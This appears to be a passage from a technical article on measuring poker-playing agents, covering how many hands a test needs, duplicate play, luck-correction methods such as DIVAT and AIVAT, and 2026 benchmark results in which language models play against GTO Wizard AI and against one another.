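Researchers had the same problem when they tested poker programs against people. In April and May 2015, Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 heads-up hands against four leading specialists at a casino in Pittsburgh. The professionals finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. The organisers had even reduced the luck by dealing the same hands twice, with the two sides' cards swapped.

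Ganzfried (2015), one of Claudico's creators, calls the match a "relatively decisive win for the humans" in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*. The result was significant at the 90% level but not at the usual 95%, which makes the match a statistical tie by the usual standard, and Burch and colleagues find it hard to draw a conclusion from it. Ganzfried's figures imply a standard error of about 5 bb/100, so the result is consistent with anything from equal skill to a human edge of almost 20 bb/100.

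In January 2017 Libratus, a successor from the same university, played 120,000 hands against four professionals and won by 14.7 bb/100. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that this time the result was statistically significant. Both the larger margin and the longer match helped make it so. If the professionals who beat Claudico by 9.16 bb/100 had kept up that margin for 120,000 hands, their win would have been significant too.

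Professionals often play far fewer hands to settle their rivalries. Ganzfried mentions two challenge matches of 15,000 hands involving members of the team that played Claudico. Doug Polk beat Ben Sulsky by 24.67 bb/100, and Dong Kim beat Nick Frame by 13.87. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the standard error for a match of this length is about 11 bb/100, so Polk's win would be statistically significant but Kim's would not.

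### The luckiest of many

Ranking many models creates a further problem, because the top model is often one of the luckiest. Suppose nine equally good models play a tournament in which each result has a standard error of 16 bb/100, as in PokerBattle.ai. On average, the winner will make about 25 bb/100 through luck alone, about half of what o3 won.

Testing many models also produces false discoveries. If ten models are equally good, the chance that at least one will appear to win by a statistically significant margin is about 22%. With a 5% error rate for each of their 45 pairings, about two pairs will seem to differ. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, a difference has to exceed 3.26 standard errors instead of 1.96, so detecting the same difference takes almost three times as many hands.

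The winner's measured win rate is also probably too high, because good luck helped it finish first. A tester can correct for this by picking the winner from one set of hands and measuring its win rate on a new set.

Some organisers report ties instead of ranking every agent in strict order. For one no-limit event at the Annual Computer Poker Competition, a contest between specialist programs, the organisers noted that Nyx, Prelude and Slumbot were "not separated by a statistically significant margin".

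Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues criticise earlier tests of language models for relying on a few thousand hands. Their own contest used 900,000, which put GPT-5.2 clearly in first place, with an interval of 40 to 54 bb/100, but did not settle the order of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose intervals of 12 to 24 and 6 to 20 overlap. Each pair of models played only 20,000 hands. With a standard deviation of 13 bb per hand, a match of that length has an 80% chance of detecting an edge only if it is at least 26 bb/100.

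### The price of a hand

Cost is a major reason matches between language models are short. A reasoning model may write pages of text before each action, developers charge for that text, and one hand can require several actions. Ohanian's 15,000 hands cost $234, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounted for $118 and DeepSeek's model for $3. At the same prices, a match of 530,000 hands between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 would cost about $22,000.

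Larger models and longer reasoning cost more. In jazarwil's project, a six-player game with the most expensive models cost about $30, compared with $6 for a four-player game with small ones, and jazarwil said the expense was why there weren't more games. At the prices Provost and colleagues paid for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, 530,000 hands would cost about $200,000. A fixed budget therefore covers the fewest hands for the most expensive models, which are often the ones people most want to compare.

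Halving the standard error takes four times as many hands. Researchers can avoid playing that many by reducing the standard deviation per hand. They can replay the same cards with the seats exchanged, or subtract an estimate of each player's luck from the results. A method that cuts the standard deviation to a third needs only a ninth of the hands for the same standard error.

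## How can luck be taken out of the score?

After a match between two programs, the tester knows every card, including those never shown, and sometimes the probability a player gave each action. This is enough to estimate how lucky each side was and adjust the score. The simplest method is to deal the same cards twice. The most powerful, AIVAT, can match the precision of the unadjusted score with a tenth of the hands or fewer.

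### Dealing the same cards twice

In duplicate play, two tables receive the same cards with the seats exchanged, so each side plays both the good and the bad hands. The University of Alberta used this method in 2007, when its limit hold'em program Polaris played two professionals, Ali Eslami and Phil Laak. If Eslami held a pair of aces at one table, Polaris held the same aces against Laak at the other.

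| Winnings ($) | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eslami | +395 | −2,495 | −635 | +460 | −2,275 |
| Laak | −465 | +1,570 | +1,455 | +110 | +2,670 |
| Combined | −70 | −925 | +820 | +570 | +395 |

Taken alone, Laak's result looks like a clear win for the humans and Eslami's like a clear win for Polaris. Together the two men finished $395 ahead, about 20 of the larger bets, and the university counted the match as a human win. That lead is weak evidence that they were the better players, because the standard error of the total is about $1,600, judging by how much the combined score varied between sessions.

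Duplicate play works because a player's results on the two deals tend to be opposites. If one hand has variance *V* (the square of the standard deviation) and the two results have correlation *ρ*, the average of the pair has variance

*V*(1 + *ρ*)/2.

For two unrelated hands, *ρ* is zero and the variance is *V*/2. If *ρ* were −1, the luck would cancel completely. That would happen if both sides always did the same thing in the same situation, because the second deal would then be a mirror image of the first.

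Real players act differently at the two tables, and once they do, the results are no longer comparable. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues describe such a case in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*. Alice raises with two jacks, and Bob calls with the six and five of hearts. The flop brings two more sixes, and Bob wins nine small bets (the fixed bet of the early rounds). If Alice gets the six and five in the replay and folds immediately, Bob wins only a tiny pot with the jacks, and Alice isn't compensated for Bob's lucky flop. Even two copies of one program can diverge like this, because a program with a mixed strategy chooses some actions at random and may bluff at only one of the tables.

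Duplicate play reduces the effect of luck much more in limit hold'em than in no-limit. Davidson (2014), in *The Baseline Approach to Agent Evaluation*, measured this in matches between the top programs at the 2013 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Duplicate play cut the standard error by about 63% in two-player limit hold'em but only about 20% in no-limit, where it therefore takes roughly a third fewer hands to reach the same precision. The difference is probably because no-limit players choose their bet sizes, so play at the tables diverges sooner and a huge pot can arise at just one of them.

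Extra players make duplicate play harder to organise. Three players can sit in 6 different orders, and six players in 720. *Baseline* (Davidson, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) describes a six-player contest between human teams that used only six orders. The organisers still had to prepare 432 decks for 72 hands. When someone turned over a card too early at one table, the organisers had to remove that hand from the results at all six tables.

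### Players who remember

A person would recognise a replayed hand, so duplicate matches against people need two humans at separate tables, who are scored as a team. The team score can be unfair to one of them. In a 1,000-hand no-limit match that Davidson and colleagues analysed, one professional won 4 big blinds per 100 hands against a program and the other lost 160. The team's loss was statistically significant after the duplicate correction, although the winning player's own result was a statistical tie.

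A language model normally remembers earlier hands only if the harness includes them in the prompt. In that case, the tester has to use separate copies of the model for the two deals, and the copies may learn different things. In *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, Billings and Kan report this problem with Vexbot, a program that adapted to its opponent. Depending on the cards it saw, Vexbot could become wildly aggressive in one run and passive in another, so exchanging the seats no longer gave a fair comparison.

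### Subtracting a measure of luck

Instead of replaying the cards, a tester can measure luck directly and subtract it. The measure must have a known average. A player should receive a pair of aces about 45 times in 10,000 hands. If one player gets 60 and each pair is worth about 10 big blinds, the tester can take 150 big blinds off that player's winnings. Statisticians call such a measure a control variate. If *X* is the result of a hand and *Y* is the measure of luck, the corrected result is

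*X* − *c*(*Y* − average of *Y*),

where *c* is a fixed number, such as the 10 big blinds for aces. The term in brackets averages zero over many hands, so the correction leaves the expected result alone. With the best choice of *c*, the variance falls by a fraction *ρ*², where *ρ* is now the correlation between *X* and *Y*. A correlation of 0.6 cuts the variance by 36% and the standard deviation by 20%. A correlation of 0.95 cuts the standard deviation by 69%.

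Davidson and colleagues measure luck by having a poker program play both sides of every hand in the match, with the same cards, and recording what it wins in each seat. If the program wins 30 big blinds in a seat, the cards probably favoured that seat. The program's average winnings are known to be zero, because the game is zero-sum and both players spend equal time in each seat. The program plays each hand fifty times to reduce the luck in its own choices.

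This baseline method can correct one person's score without a teammate and without knowing how either player makes decisions. A tester could apply it to a match between two language models with any competent poker program and a record of the cards. But in no-limit hold'em, Davidson found it no better than duplicate play, with the same reduction of about 20% for the top programs. The method accounts for the cards but not for how the players played them. For example, the program may have played for a tiny pot in a hand where the real players went all-in.

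### Comparing each decision with ordinary play

Darse's Ignorant Value Assessment Tool (DIVAT), named after Darse Billings, compares the players' betting in each round with how two straightforward players would have bet the same cards. These straightforward players bet good hands, fold bad ones, and never bluff or set traps. The score for the round is the difference between the actual and straightforward betting, valued by each player's chance of winning the pot.

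In Billings and Kan's example from limit hold'em, Alfred holds the ace and king of clubs, and Betty holds the seven and six of hearts. After the turn, Alfred has a pair of kings, and only 4 of the 44 remaining cards would give Betty the better hand. The pot holds 10 small bets when Alfred bets two more and Betty calls. The straightforward play was to fold, which would have given Alfred a profit of 5 small bets. After the call, Alfred has a 10/11 chance of winning a pot of 14, having put in 7, so his expected profit is 14 × 10/11 − 7 = 5.73. The call cost Betty an expected 0.73 small bets.

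The river is one of the four cards Betty needed. Alfred bets, Betty raises, and Alfred calls, losing 11 small bets in total. DIVAT scores this round as zero because straightforward players would have bet the same way. Alfred's DIVAT score for the whole hand is +1.46 small bets.

Two Alberta programs, PsOpti4 and PsOpti6, allow a direct comparison of the methods. PsOpti4 had an edge of 0.112 small bets per hand over PsOpti6. Establishing that edge with 95% confidence would take about 7,260 hands by counting chips, 1,740 with duplicate play (870 pairs), 1,200 with DIVAT, and 900 with duplicate play and DIVAT together.

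Correcting for luck can also change the interpretation of a match. In 2003 the professional Gautam Rao beat an earlier program, PsOpti1, by 0.048 small bets per hand over 7,030 hands. The DIVAT estimate of his advantage is only 0.011, which implies that most of his winnings were due to luck. Neither figure is far enough from zero to rule out equal skill.

Experts had to design DIVAT's straightforward player by hand, and did so only for two-player limit hold'em. Zinkevich and colleagues proved more generally that a tester can remove the estimated effect of every random event without biasing the score, even if the estimates are poor. AIVAT extends this idea to the players' own random choices.

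### How AIVAT corrects for an event

AIVAT stands for "action-informed value assessment tool". It starts with a rough estimate of how much a player can expect to win from any point in a hand, usually taken from a solver. Whenever something random happens, it adds a correction to the player's result:

correction = expected value before the event − estimated value after it.

The expected value before the event is the average of the estimates for all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

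Suppose two players have each put in 100 big blinds on the turn, and 11 of the 44 remaining cards would win for the first player. The first player's expected result is 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 100 = −50 big blinds. If a winning card comes, the correction is −50 − 100 = −150, which turns a profit of 100 into a loss of 50. If a losing card comes, the correction is −50 + 100 = +50, which turns a loss of 100 into the same loss of 50, so the last card no longer affects the score.

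When a player's strategy is known, Burch and colleagues apply the same formula to that player's decisions. If a program bluffs one time in six in some situation, whether it bluffs this time is as random as the next card. If it happens to bluff when the opponent was going to fold, it was lucky, and the correction removes part of that luck.

### Why bad estimates don't bias the score

Let an event have outcomes 1 to *n* with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and let *u*₁ to *u*ₙ be the estimated values after each outcome. The expected value before the event is

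*m* = *p*₁*u*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ,

and the correction after outcome *i* is *m* − *u*ᵢ. Its average over all outcomes is

*p*₁(*m* − *u*₁) + … + *p*ₙ(*m* − *u*ₙ) = *m*(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) − (*p*₁*u*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ) = *m* − *m* = 0,

because the probabilities add up to one.

This holds whatever the values of *u* are, so the estimates could be pure guesses. The cards and the players determine which events occur in a hand, but each correction averages zero whenever its event occurs, so their sum also averages zero. A player also can't look better by adjusting its play to suit the estimates. The proof requires the tester to use the right probabilities and choose the estimates without looking at the outcomes.

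Better estimates remove more of the variance. If the estimates were perfect and the tester knew both strategies, every hand could have the same corrected result, the true expected win.

### Averaging over the hands a player could have held

AIVAT also uses the fact that the opponent can't see the known player's cards, so the opponent would have acted with the same probabilities after the same betting, whatever those cards were. The tester can therefore replace the actual result with an average over all the hands the known player could have held, weighting each hand by the probability that the player would have been dealt it and bet the same way. The corrections use the same kind of average.

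The earlier bluffing game, in which the pot holds 100 chips and the bettor has a flush one time in four, shows how this works. Suppose the bettor is a program known to bet 100 chips whenever it has a flush and one time in six when it doesn't, and its opponent calls half the time.

When the program bets, it has the flush two times in three. If the opponent calls, the program wins 200 with the flush and loses 100 without it, so the average over its possible hands is (2 × 200 − 100)/3 = 100. If the opponent folds, the program wins 100 with either hand, so the average is again 100. The average result of a check is 0, because this program never checks a flush.

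The remaining luck is in whether the program bets, which it does in 3/8 of deals. If the tester correctly estimates that a bet is worth 100 and a check is worth 0, the expected value before the decision is 37.5. The correction is −62.5 after a bet and +37.5 after a check, so the corrected score is 37.5 every time. If the tester instead guesses 60 for a bet and 20 for a check, the expected value is 3/8 × 60 + 5/8 × 20 = 35, and the corrections are −25 and +15. The last column of the table reverses the correct estimates, using 0 for a bet and 100 for a check.

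| Event | Share of deals | Chips won | Averaged over hands | Correct estimates | Poor estimates | Backwards estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets the flush, opponent calls | 1/8 | 200 | 100 | 37.5 | 75 | 162.5 |
| Bets the flush, opponent folds | 1/8 | 100 | 100 | 37.5 | 75 | 162.5 |
| Bluffs, opponent calls | 1/16 | −100 | 100 | 37.5 | 75 | 162.5 |
| Bluffs, opponent folds | 1/16 | 100 | 100 | 37.5 | 75 | 162.5 |
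| Checks | 5/8 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 15 | −37.5 |
| **Average** | | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| **Standard deviation** | | 78 | 48 | 0 | 29 | 97 |

The average is right in every column. Even the poor estimates remove more than half of the standard deviation, but the backwards estimates make the score noisier than a simple count of chips.

In this example, the opponent's decision doesn't change the averaged score, because the program bluffs at exactly the equilibrium rate. In the real game, the opponent's random choices generally still affect the result, because the tester doesn't know their probabilities and so can't average over them.

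### How many hands AIVAT saves

Burch and colleagues ran a million-hand match between two copies of a weak program. Correcting only for the cards reduced the standard deviation by 18%. Averaging over possible hands as well brought the total reduction to 38%, and the full method brought it to 69%, lowering the standard deviation from about 13 big blinds per hand to 4.

By the sample-size rule, cutting the standard deviation threefold reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of about nine, and this slightly larger cut reduces it by a factor of about ten. The next table applies the measured cuts to the 260,000 hands needed to detect an edge of 5 bb/100 without any correction.

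| Method | Cut in standard deviation or error | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 260,000 |
| Chance corrections only | 18% | 175,000 |
| Duplicate play or baseline method | 20% | 166,000 |
| Chance corrections and averaging over hands | 38% | 100,000 |
| AIVAT, rough estimates | 69% | 25,000 |
| AIVAT, DeepStack's estimates | 85% | 6,000 |

The cuts come from different matches, so small differences between the rows mean little.

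The earlier 69% figure relied on crude estimates from a simplified game that treated most deals of the cards as identical. In the much smaller game of Leduc hold'em, where Burch and colleagues could compute nearly perfect estimates, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when two equilibrium players met. When an opponent who called or raised at random replaced one of them, the reduction fell to 75% using only the equilibrium player's strategy and 69% using both players' strategies. It fell because the estimates assumed sensible play on both sides. Using both strategies presumably did worse because the extra corrections relied on estimates that didn't fit the random player. The same could happen when a tester uses a solver's estimates to score a language model that plays badly.

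### DeepStack

The 85% figure comes from DeepStack, a no-limit poker program that Burch and colleagues helped to build. In late 2016 it played 44,852 heads-up hands against 33 professionals and won by 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% confidence interval of ±22. Correcting the results with AIVAT, using DeepStack's own estimates, gave a margin of 48.6 ± 4. Burch and colleagues calculate that the correction reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of 44, although the two intervals imply a factor closer to 30.

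DeepStack's overall win was statistically significant even without AIVAT's correction for luck. The correction made the most difference to the results against individual players, some of whom had finished ahead in chips.

| Opponent | DeepStack's win rate in chips (bb/100) | Luck-adjusted win rate (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −51.5 ± 57.5 | 7.0 ± 11.9 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −8.7 ± 75.3 | 41.1 ± 13.8 |
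| Phil Laak | 77.4 ± 67.7 | 21.2 ± 14.3 |
| All 33 players | 49.2 ± 22.0 | 48.6 ± 4.0 |

Eleven players completed the 3,000 hands the organisers asked for. DeepStack was ahead of all eleven when scored with AIVAT, and its lead was statistically significant against everyone except Sturc.

DeepStack also played 28 knockout matches, in which the players kept their chips from hand to hand until one had none. It won 14 and lost 14. Burch and colleagues estimated the chance of winning from each player's share of the chips, and corrected that estimate for luck instead of correcting the winnings. They estimated that DeepStack had a 59% chance of winning a match, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points, while the win count alone gave 50%, plus or minus 20 points.

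### Pluribus

In 2019, Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's program for six-player no-limit hold'em, played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals. Its raw score was a loss of 7 bb/100, with a standard error of 8.8. The score corrected with AIVAT was a win of 4.8 bb/100, with a standard error of 2.5.

The two results don't conflict, because the loss in chips was less than one standard error from zero. The corrected win is 1.92 standard errors above zero, which passes a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was winning but falls just short of the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. This is reasonable evidence that Pluribus was better than its opponents, though much weaker than the evidence for DeepStack.

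Outsiders can't repeat the calculation, because the public records contain the hands but not the probabilities behind Pluribus's actions. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, which Sandholm co-wrote, reports estimates made without those probabilities. Correcting only for the cards showed Pluribus losing 9.8 bb/100 and reduced the standard error only from 8.8 to 8.5. A newer method gave less weight to hands with uncertain estimates, which reduced the standard error to 7.5 but risked a small bias. With that method, about 27% fewer hands are needed for the same precision as with no correction, whereas full AIVAT saved more than 90%.

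The same paper shows why the tester must fix the estimates before seeing the results. When Kim and Sandholm minimized variance by fitting the estimates to the 10,000 hands themselves, every player at the table appeared to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other fitted estimates, they could "prove" with overwhelming statistical significance that any chosen player had won, or that the same player had lost. The proof that the corrections average zero does not apply when the estimates depend on the outcomes. Anyone who publishes luck-adjusted rankings should therefore publish the value estimates before the match.

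### Matches between language models

Full AIVAT needs the action probabilities of at least one player. A solver can supply them, so full AIVAT works when a language model plays against a solver, as in the GTO Wizard Benchmark. A commercial language model usually returns only the action it chose. In a match between two such models, AIVAT can correct only for the luck of the cards, which in no-limit hold'em has reduced the number of hands needed by about 7% to 40%.

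A tester could estimate a model's probabilities by giving it the same situation many times. This would take a lot of computation, because averaging over possible hands requires repeating this for each of roughly a thousand other pairs of cards, at every decision. Even with the temperature set to zero, the tester wouldn't know how the model would have played the other hands.

Even a perfect correction for luck estimates only the agent's average win against this opponent, with this harness and these rules, just as counting chips over a very long match would. If the agent folds too often to large bets but the opponent never makes any, the mistake loses no chips, so the luck-adjusted win rate doesn't reflect it.

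## How well do language models play, and how much is due to prompts and tools?

In spring 2026, the best language models playing from a simple prompt lost about 13 to 18 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) to a near-equilibrium poker program. The much older GPT-4 lost 136 bb/100. Scores can also depend heavily on the harness built around the model. Expert-written rules roughly halve the newer models' losses, and the same rules with no language model do as well as the best model does without the rules.

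### Results against GTO Wizard AI

In March 2026, Provost and colleagues published results for 15 language-model configurations and four very simple agents. Each played 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, with stacks reset to 200 big blinds before each hand. The models had no calculator, no solver and no examples of good play. AIVAT corrected the scores for luck.

| Agent | Luck-adjusted win rate (bb/100) | Standard error | Cost of 5,000 hands |
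|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | $1,041 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | $1,915 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 | $288 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | $323 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 | $142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 | $177 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | $72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 | $123 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 | $59 |
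| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | – |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 | $612 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 | $34 |
| Always folds | −64.6 | 1.7 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | 9.1 | $15 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | $403 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 | $3 |
| Always checks or calls | −241.0 | 13.4 | – |
| Acts at random | −284.9 | 15.1 | – |
| Always goes all-in | −380.6 | 2.2 | – |

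An agent that always folds is a useful baseline because it loses little more than its blinds. GPT-4 lost twice as much, so it would have done better by folding every hand. Grok 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored slightly above this baseline, but their margins were smaller than or close to their standard errors.

Models play much better when they reason before each action. GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 bb/100 without reasoning and 17.8 with the maximum amount, a gap of five standard errors. The highest reasoning setting may not be worth its price. GPT-5.3 cost 3.6 times as much at the extra-high setting as at the high setting, and the two scores differ by less than half a standard error. Long reasoning is also slow. GPT-5.4 needed 636 hours to play its 5,000 hands, or nearly eight minutes a hand.

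A loss of 16 bb/100 is harder to interpret. Provost and colleagues write that models are "progressing toward the level of human professional play", but they tested no human players. Professionals lost a similar 14.7 bb/100 in 2017, but they were playing a different program, Libratus. Slumbot, the champion program of 2018, lost 19.4 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI in 2022, so by this measure the best language models are about as good as Slumbot. This comparison is indirect, and it overstates the skill of predictable players because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponent. A direct match against Slumbot would be better evidence, and Slumbot has been open to outside developers since 2021.

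### The top five are too close to rank

GPT-5.3 at its highest setting came first, 6.2 bb/100 ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 in fifth place. The standard error of that difference is 6.0, so the gap is about what luck alone would produce between two equal players. Confirming the 1.8 bb/100 gap between first and second place would take about 280,000 hands for each model, even with AIVAT, and cost around $165,000.

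The larger gaps between models are real. GPT-5.3 was almost four standard errors ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and every model in the top five was clearly better than Grok 4. Correcting for luck matters even for these broad conclusions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both finished ahead of GTO Wizard AI in chips, Claude by 21 bb/100, and without AIVAT's luck correction a tester might have concluded that both had beaten it.

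Provost and colleagues report uncertainty in two different ways in their main results, so readers can easily misjudge which differences are significant. They describe the number after each ± as "the standard deviation of the match", meaning the standard error of the win rate, but this is true only for the GPT-5 models. For every other agent, the number is about 1.96 times the standard error given in their appendix, which makes it half the width of a 95% confidence interval. Claude Opus 4.6's result of −20.4 ± 8.6 therefore looks more than twice as uncertain as GPT-5.4's −17.8 ± 3.7, although the standard errors are 4.4 and 3.7. The table above uses the appendix figures throughout.

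*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports results for two newer models against the same opponent. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 ± 2.5 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 ± 2.8 (± one standard error). GPT-5.5 has the best score of any model with a plain prompt, but it is less than one standard error ahead of GPT-5.3.

GPT-5.4 scored less than half a standard error below the older GPT-5.3, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below it by even less. Gaps this small could be due to chance, so no further explanation is necessary. Li and colleagues, however, see a paradox in the newer models' lower scores and suggest that a model that considers more factors may find it harder to decide which one matters.

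GTO Wizard summarizes the results on its *AI Poker Leaderboard* as "Every major LLM benchmarked. None have won." Laboratories have released stronger models since spring 2026, so the scores here may understate how well the best models play now.

### Misread cards and predictable play

Some of the models' mistakes come from misreading the cards rather than from poor strategy. Provost and colleagues found that all the models they tested sometimes get the suits wrong, and that GPT-5.3 does so in about 2% of hands. Dealt the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades, GPT-5.3 reasoned as if the two cards had the same suit and could easily make a flush. The mistake usually happens before the flop and persists for the rest of the hand.

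Models also make worse errors, such as misreading the cards. GPT-4 concluded that a board with three fives showed five of a kind, which is impossible with a standard deck. Claude Opus 4.5 counted one king on the board twice. In an example from Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 held a four on a board with two fours and two threes, which makes a full house, but it described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair.

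Provost and colleagues think these errors explain part of the gap between the models and GTO Wizard AI, but for GPT-5.3 that part is probably small. It loses 16 big blinds in 100 hands and misreads the suits in two of them, so each misreading would have to lose eight big blinds to account for the whole loss. Folding loses well under one big blind, and whether two cards share a suit seldom decides a big pot.

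Models also lose track of their chips. Vals AI published the reasoning of a model that had a pair of aces and 209 chips. After calling a raise to 120, which should have left 89, the model believed it had 149. On the flop it bet 150 and wrote that this was about a third of its stack and would leave 59. It still won 467 chips, the best result any model got with those aces, and Vals AI praised its play.

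A second weakness is that the models hardly mix their actions. When GPT-5.3 is the big blind and its opponent raises, it re-raises with only the very best hands and calls with almost everything else. An observant opponent would know to fold whenever GPT-5.3 re-raised. Provost and colleagues think this happens because the models look for the best play with the cards they hold, and don't consider all the hands the opponent might think they have.

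The evidence is a set of charts showing how often each model raised, called or folded with each of the 169 types of starting hand. If the charts come from the same 5,000 hands, each type came up about 15 times in each seat. That is enough to show a general pattern but not exact frequencies.

GTO Wizard AI doesn't look for patterns to exploit, so the score hardly reflects this predictability. A harness could make mixing easier by supplying a random number between 0 and 1 at each decision. To bluff a third of the time, the model could then bluff whenever the number was below one third. It would still have to determine the right bluffing frequency itself.

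### When language models play one another

Google's Game Arena had two poker winners in February 2026. GPT-5.2 came first by a clear margin in the main ranking, which was based on the 900,000-hand contest between ten models that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe. Kelly also announced a three-day knockout tournament for the top eight models. OpenAI's o3 won it, according to *awesome poker ai*, an online list of poker research and software that also promotes commercial poker bots.

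The two results are compatible because a knockout is a poor way to find the best player, and the 900,000 hands are much better evidence. The winner of the knockout has to win three matches in a row, which even a model with an 80% chance of winning each match would do only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

GPT-5.2 also came first among the 17 models that Vals AI tested at ten-player tables. Ratings start at 1,000, and GPT-5.2 reached 1,131.8. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the cheaper models at 1.35 cents a hand, reached 1,090.3. With the rating system's standard settings, this gap means GPT-5.2 would finish ahead of DeepSeek V3.2 in about 57% of games. Gemini 3 Flash came third and cost a tenth as much as GPT-5.2.

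Vals AI found that models with very different styles could do well. GPT-5.2 played many hands and bet steadily, DeepSeek V3.2 played fewer hands but made large bets, and Gemini 3 Flash was cautious in both respects. Llama 4 Maverick did badly because it entered many pots, seldom bet, and often folded after putting chips in.

Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5.1 finished seven places below GPT-5, but some of that drop could be luck, because Vals AI requires only 50 games of 100 hands from each new model. To reduce the effect of luck, Vals AI has the new model replay some earlier games in place of one of the original players, with the same cards and opponents.

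GPT-5.2 came first in the contests between language models, winning Game Arena's main ranking, Vals AI's test and Ohanian's smaller set of heads-up matches. No other model has a comparable record. Below first place, the contest rankings no longer match those of the GTO Wizard Benchmark. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, in bb/100, for the three models that took part in both that benchmark and Game Arena.

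| Model | Game Arena (against other language models) | GTO Wizard Benchmark (against a near-equilibrium program) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +15 to +39 | −75 to −45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +12 to +24 | −32 to −12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −19 to −11 | −38 to −23 |

Grok 4 did far better than Gemini 3 Pro in Game Arena and far worse against GTO Wizard AI. The two models' uncertainty intervals don't overlap in either test, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The most likely cause is the difference in opponents, although the GTO Wizard Benchmark also used different prompts and stacks twice as deep. Grok 4 raises constantly, which makes money from players who fold too often and loses money to a program that doesn't. Game Arena therefore shows which model wins the most from other models, but not which plays most soundly.

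### How PokerSkill helps a model

Li and colleagues built PokerSkill to test how much expert advice helps models with no poker training or access to a solver. They found that models can explain the right concepts but often apply the wrong one. A single decision may involve the odds offered by the pot, the cards on the board and the opponent's earlier bets, which can point to different actions. Li and colleagues call choosing between them the "decision-binding problem", and PokerSkill makes much of that choice for the model.

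Before each decision, an ordinary program sorts the model's hand into one of 23 classes and the sequence of bets into one of about 60 patterns. It also describes the board, for example as "dry" if few straights or flushes are possible. Because the program does this exactly, the model no longer has to read the cards correctly by itself.

The program then picks the relevant advice from a library that experienced players among the authors wrote. Before the flop, the model gets a table for one of 12 situations, showing how often to take each action with each hand. After the flop, it gets general principles, such as betting with strong hands and bluffs but checking with medium-strength hands, and advice for its hand and board. On the river, it also gets advice about blockers, cards in its own hand that make certain hands less likely for the opponent. For example, if a player holds the ace of spades,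 the opponent can't have the best possible spade flush.

Finally, the program narrows down the legal actions to a few reasonable ones. It does this with two budgets, one for attacking and one for defending, which reflect how much betting a hand can stand. A player with a pair that uses the highest card on the board can usually bet in two of the three rounds after the flop and call in all three. A middle pair can call in only one or two. The rule for each budget is

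remaining budget = starting budget − total weight of the bets so far,

where larger bets, relative to the pot, have more weight.

As an invented example, suppose a hand has a defence budget of 2, a pot-sized bet has a weight of 1, and a half-pot bet has a weight of 0.5. If the opponent bets the pot on the flop and half the pot on the turn, and the player calls both, the remaining budget is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. That covers another half-pot bet on the river but not a pot-sized bet, so the program would recommend folding to a pot-sized bet. The budget gives the model a consistent plan for the whole hand, even if it considers each decision separately.

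A different rule, based on the price of a call, applies to hands that need another card to become good. A player with four cards to a flush on the turn has about a 20% chance of completing it, because 9 of the 46 unseen cards are of the right suit. Ignoring any later winnings, a call is profitable only if the bet is less than about a third of the pot.

The model chooses from the remaining actions and decides how much to bet within a given range. A final check replaces any illegal choice with the most cautious option, which happened in fewer than one hand in a thousand.

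### What the rules achieve without a model

PokerSkill improved all three models that Li and colleagues tried. They also tested the rules alone, using a program that always took the first action on the list of reasonable ones. Every agent played at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI.

| Agent | Plain prompt (bb/100) | With PokerSkill (bb/100) | Reduction in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 | 57% |
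| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 | 49% |
| Rules alone, no model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 | – |

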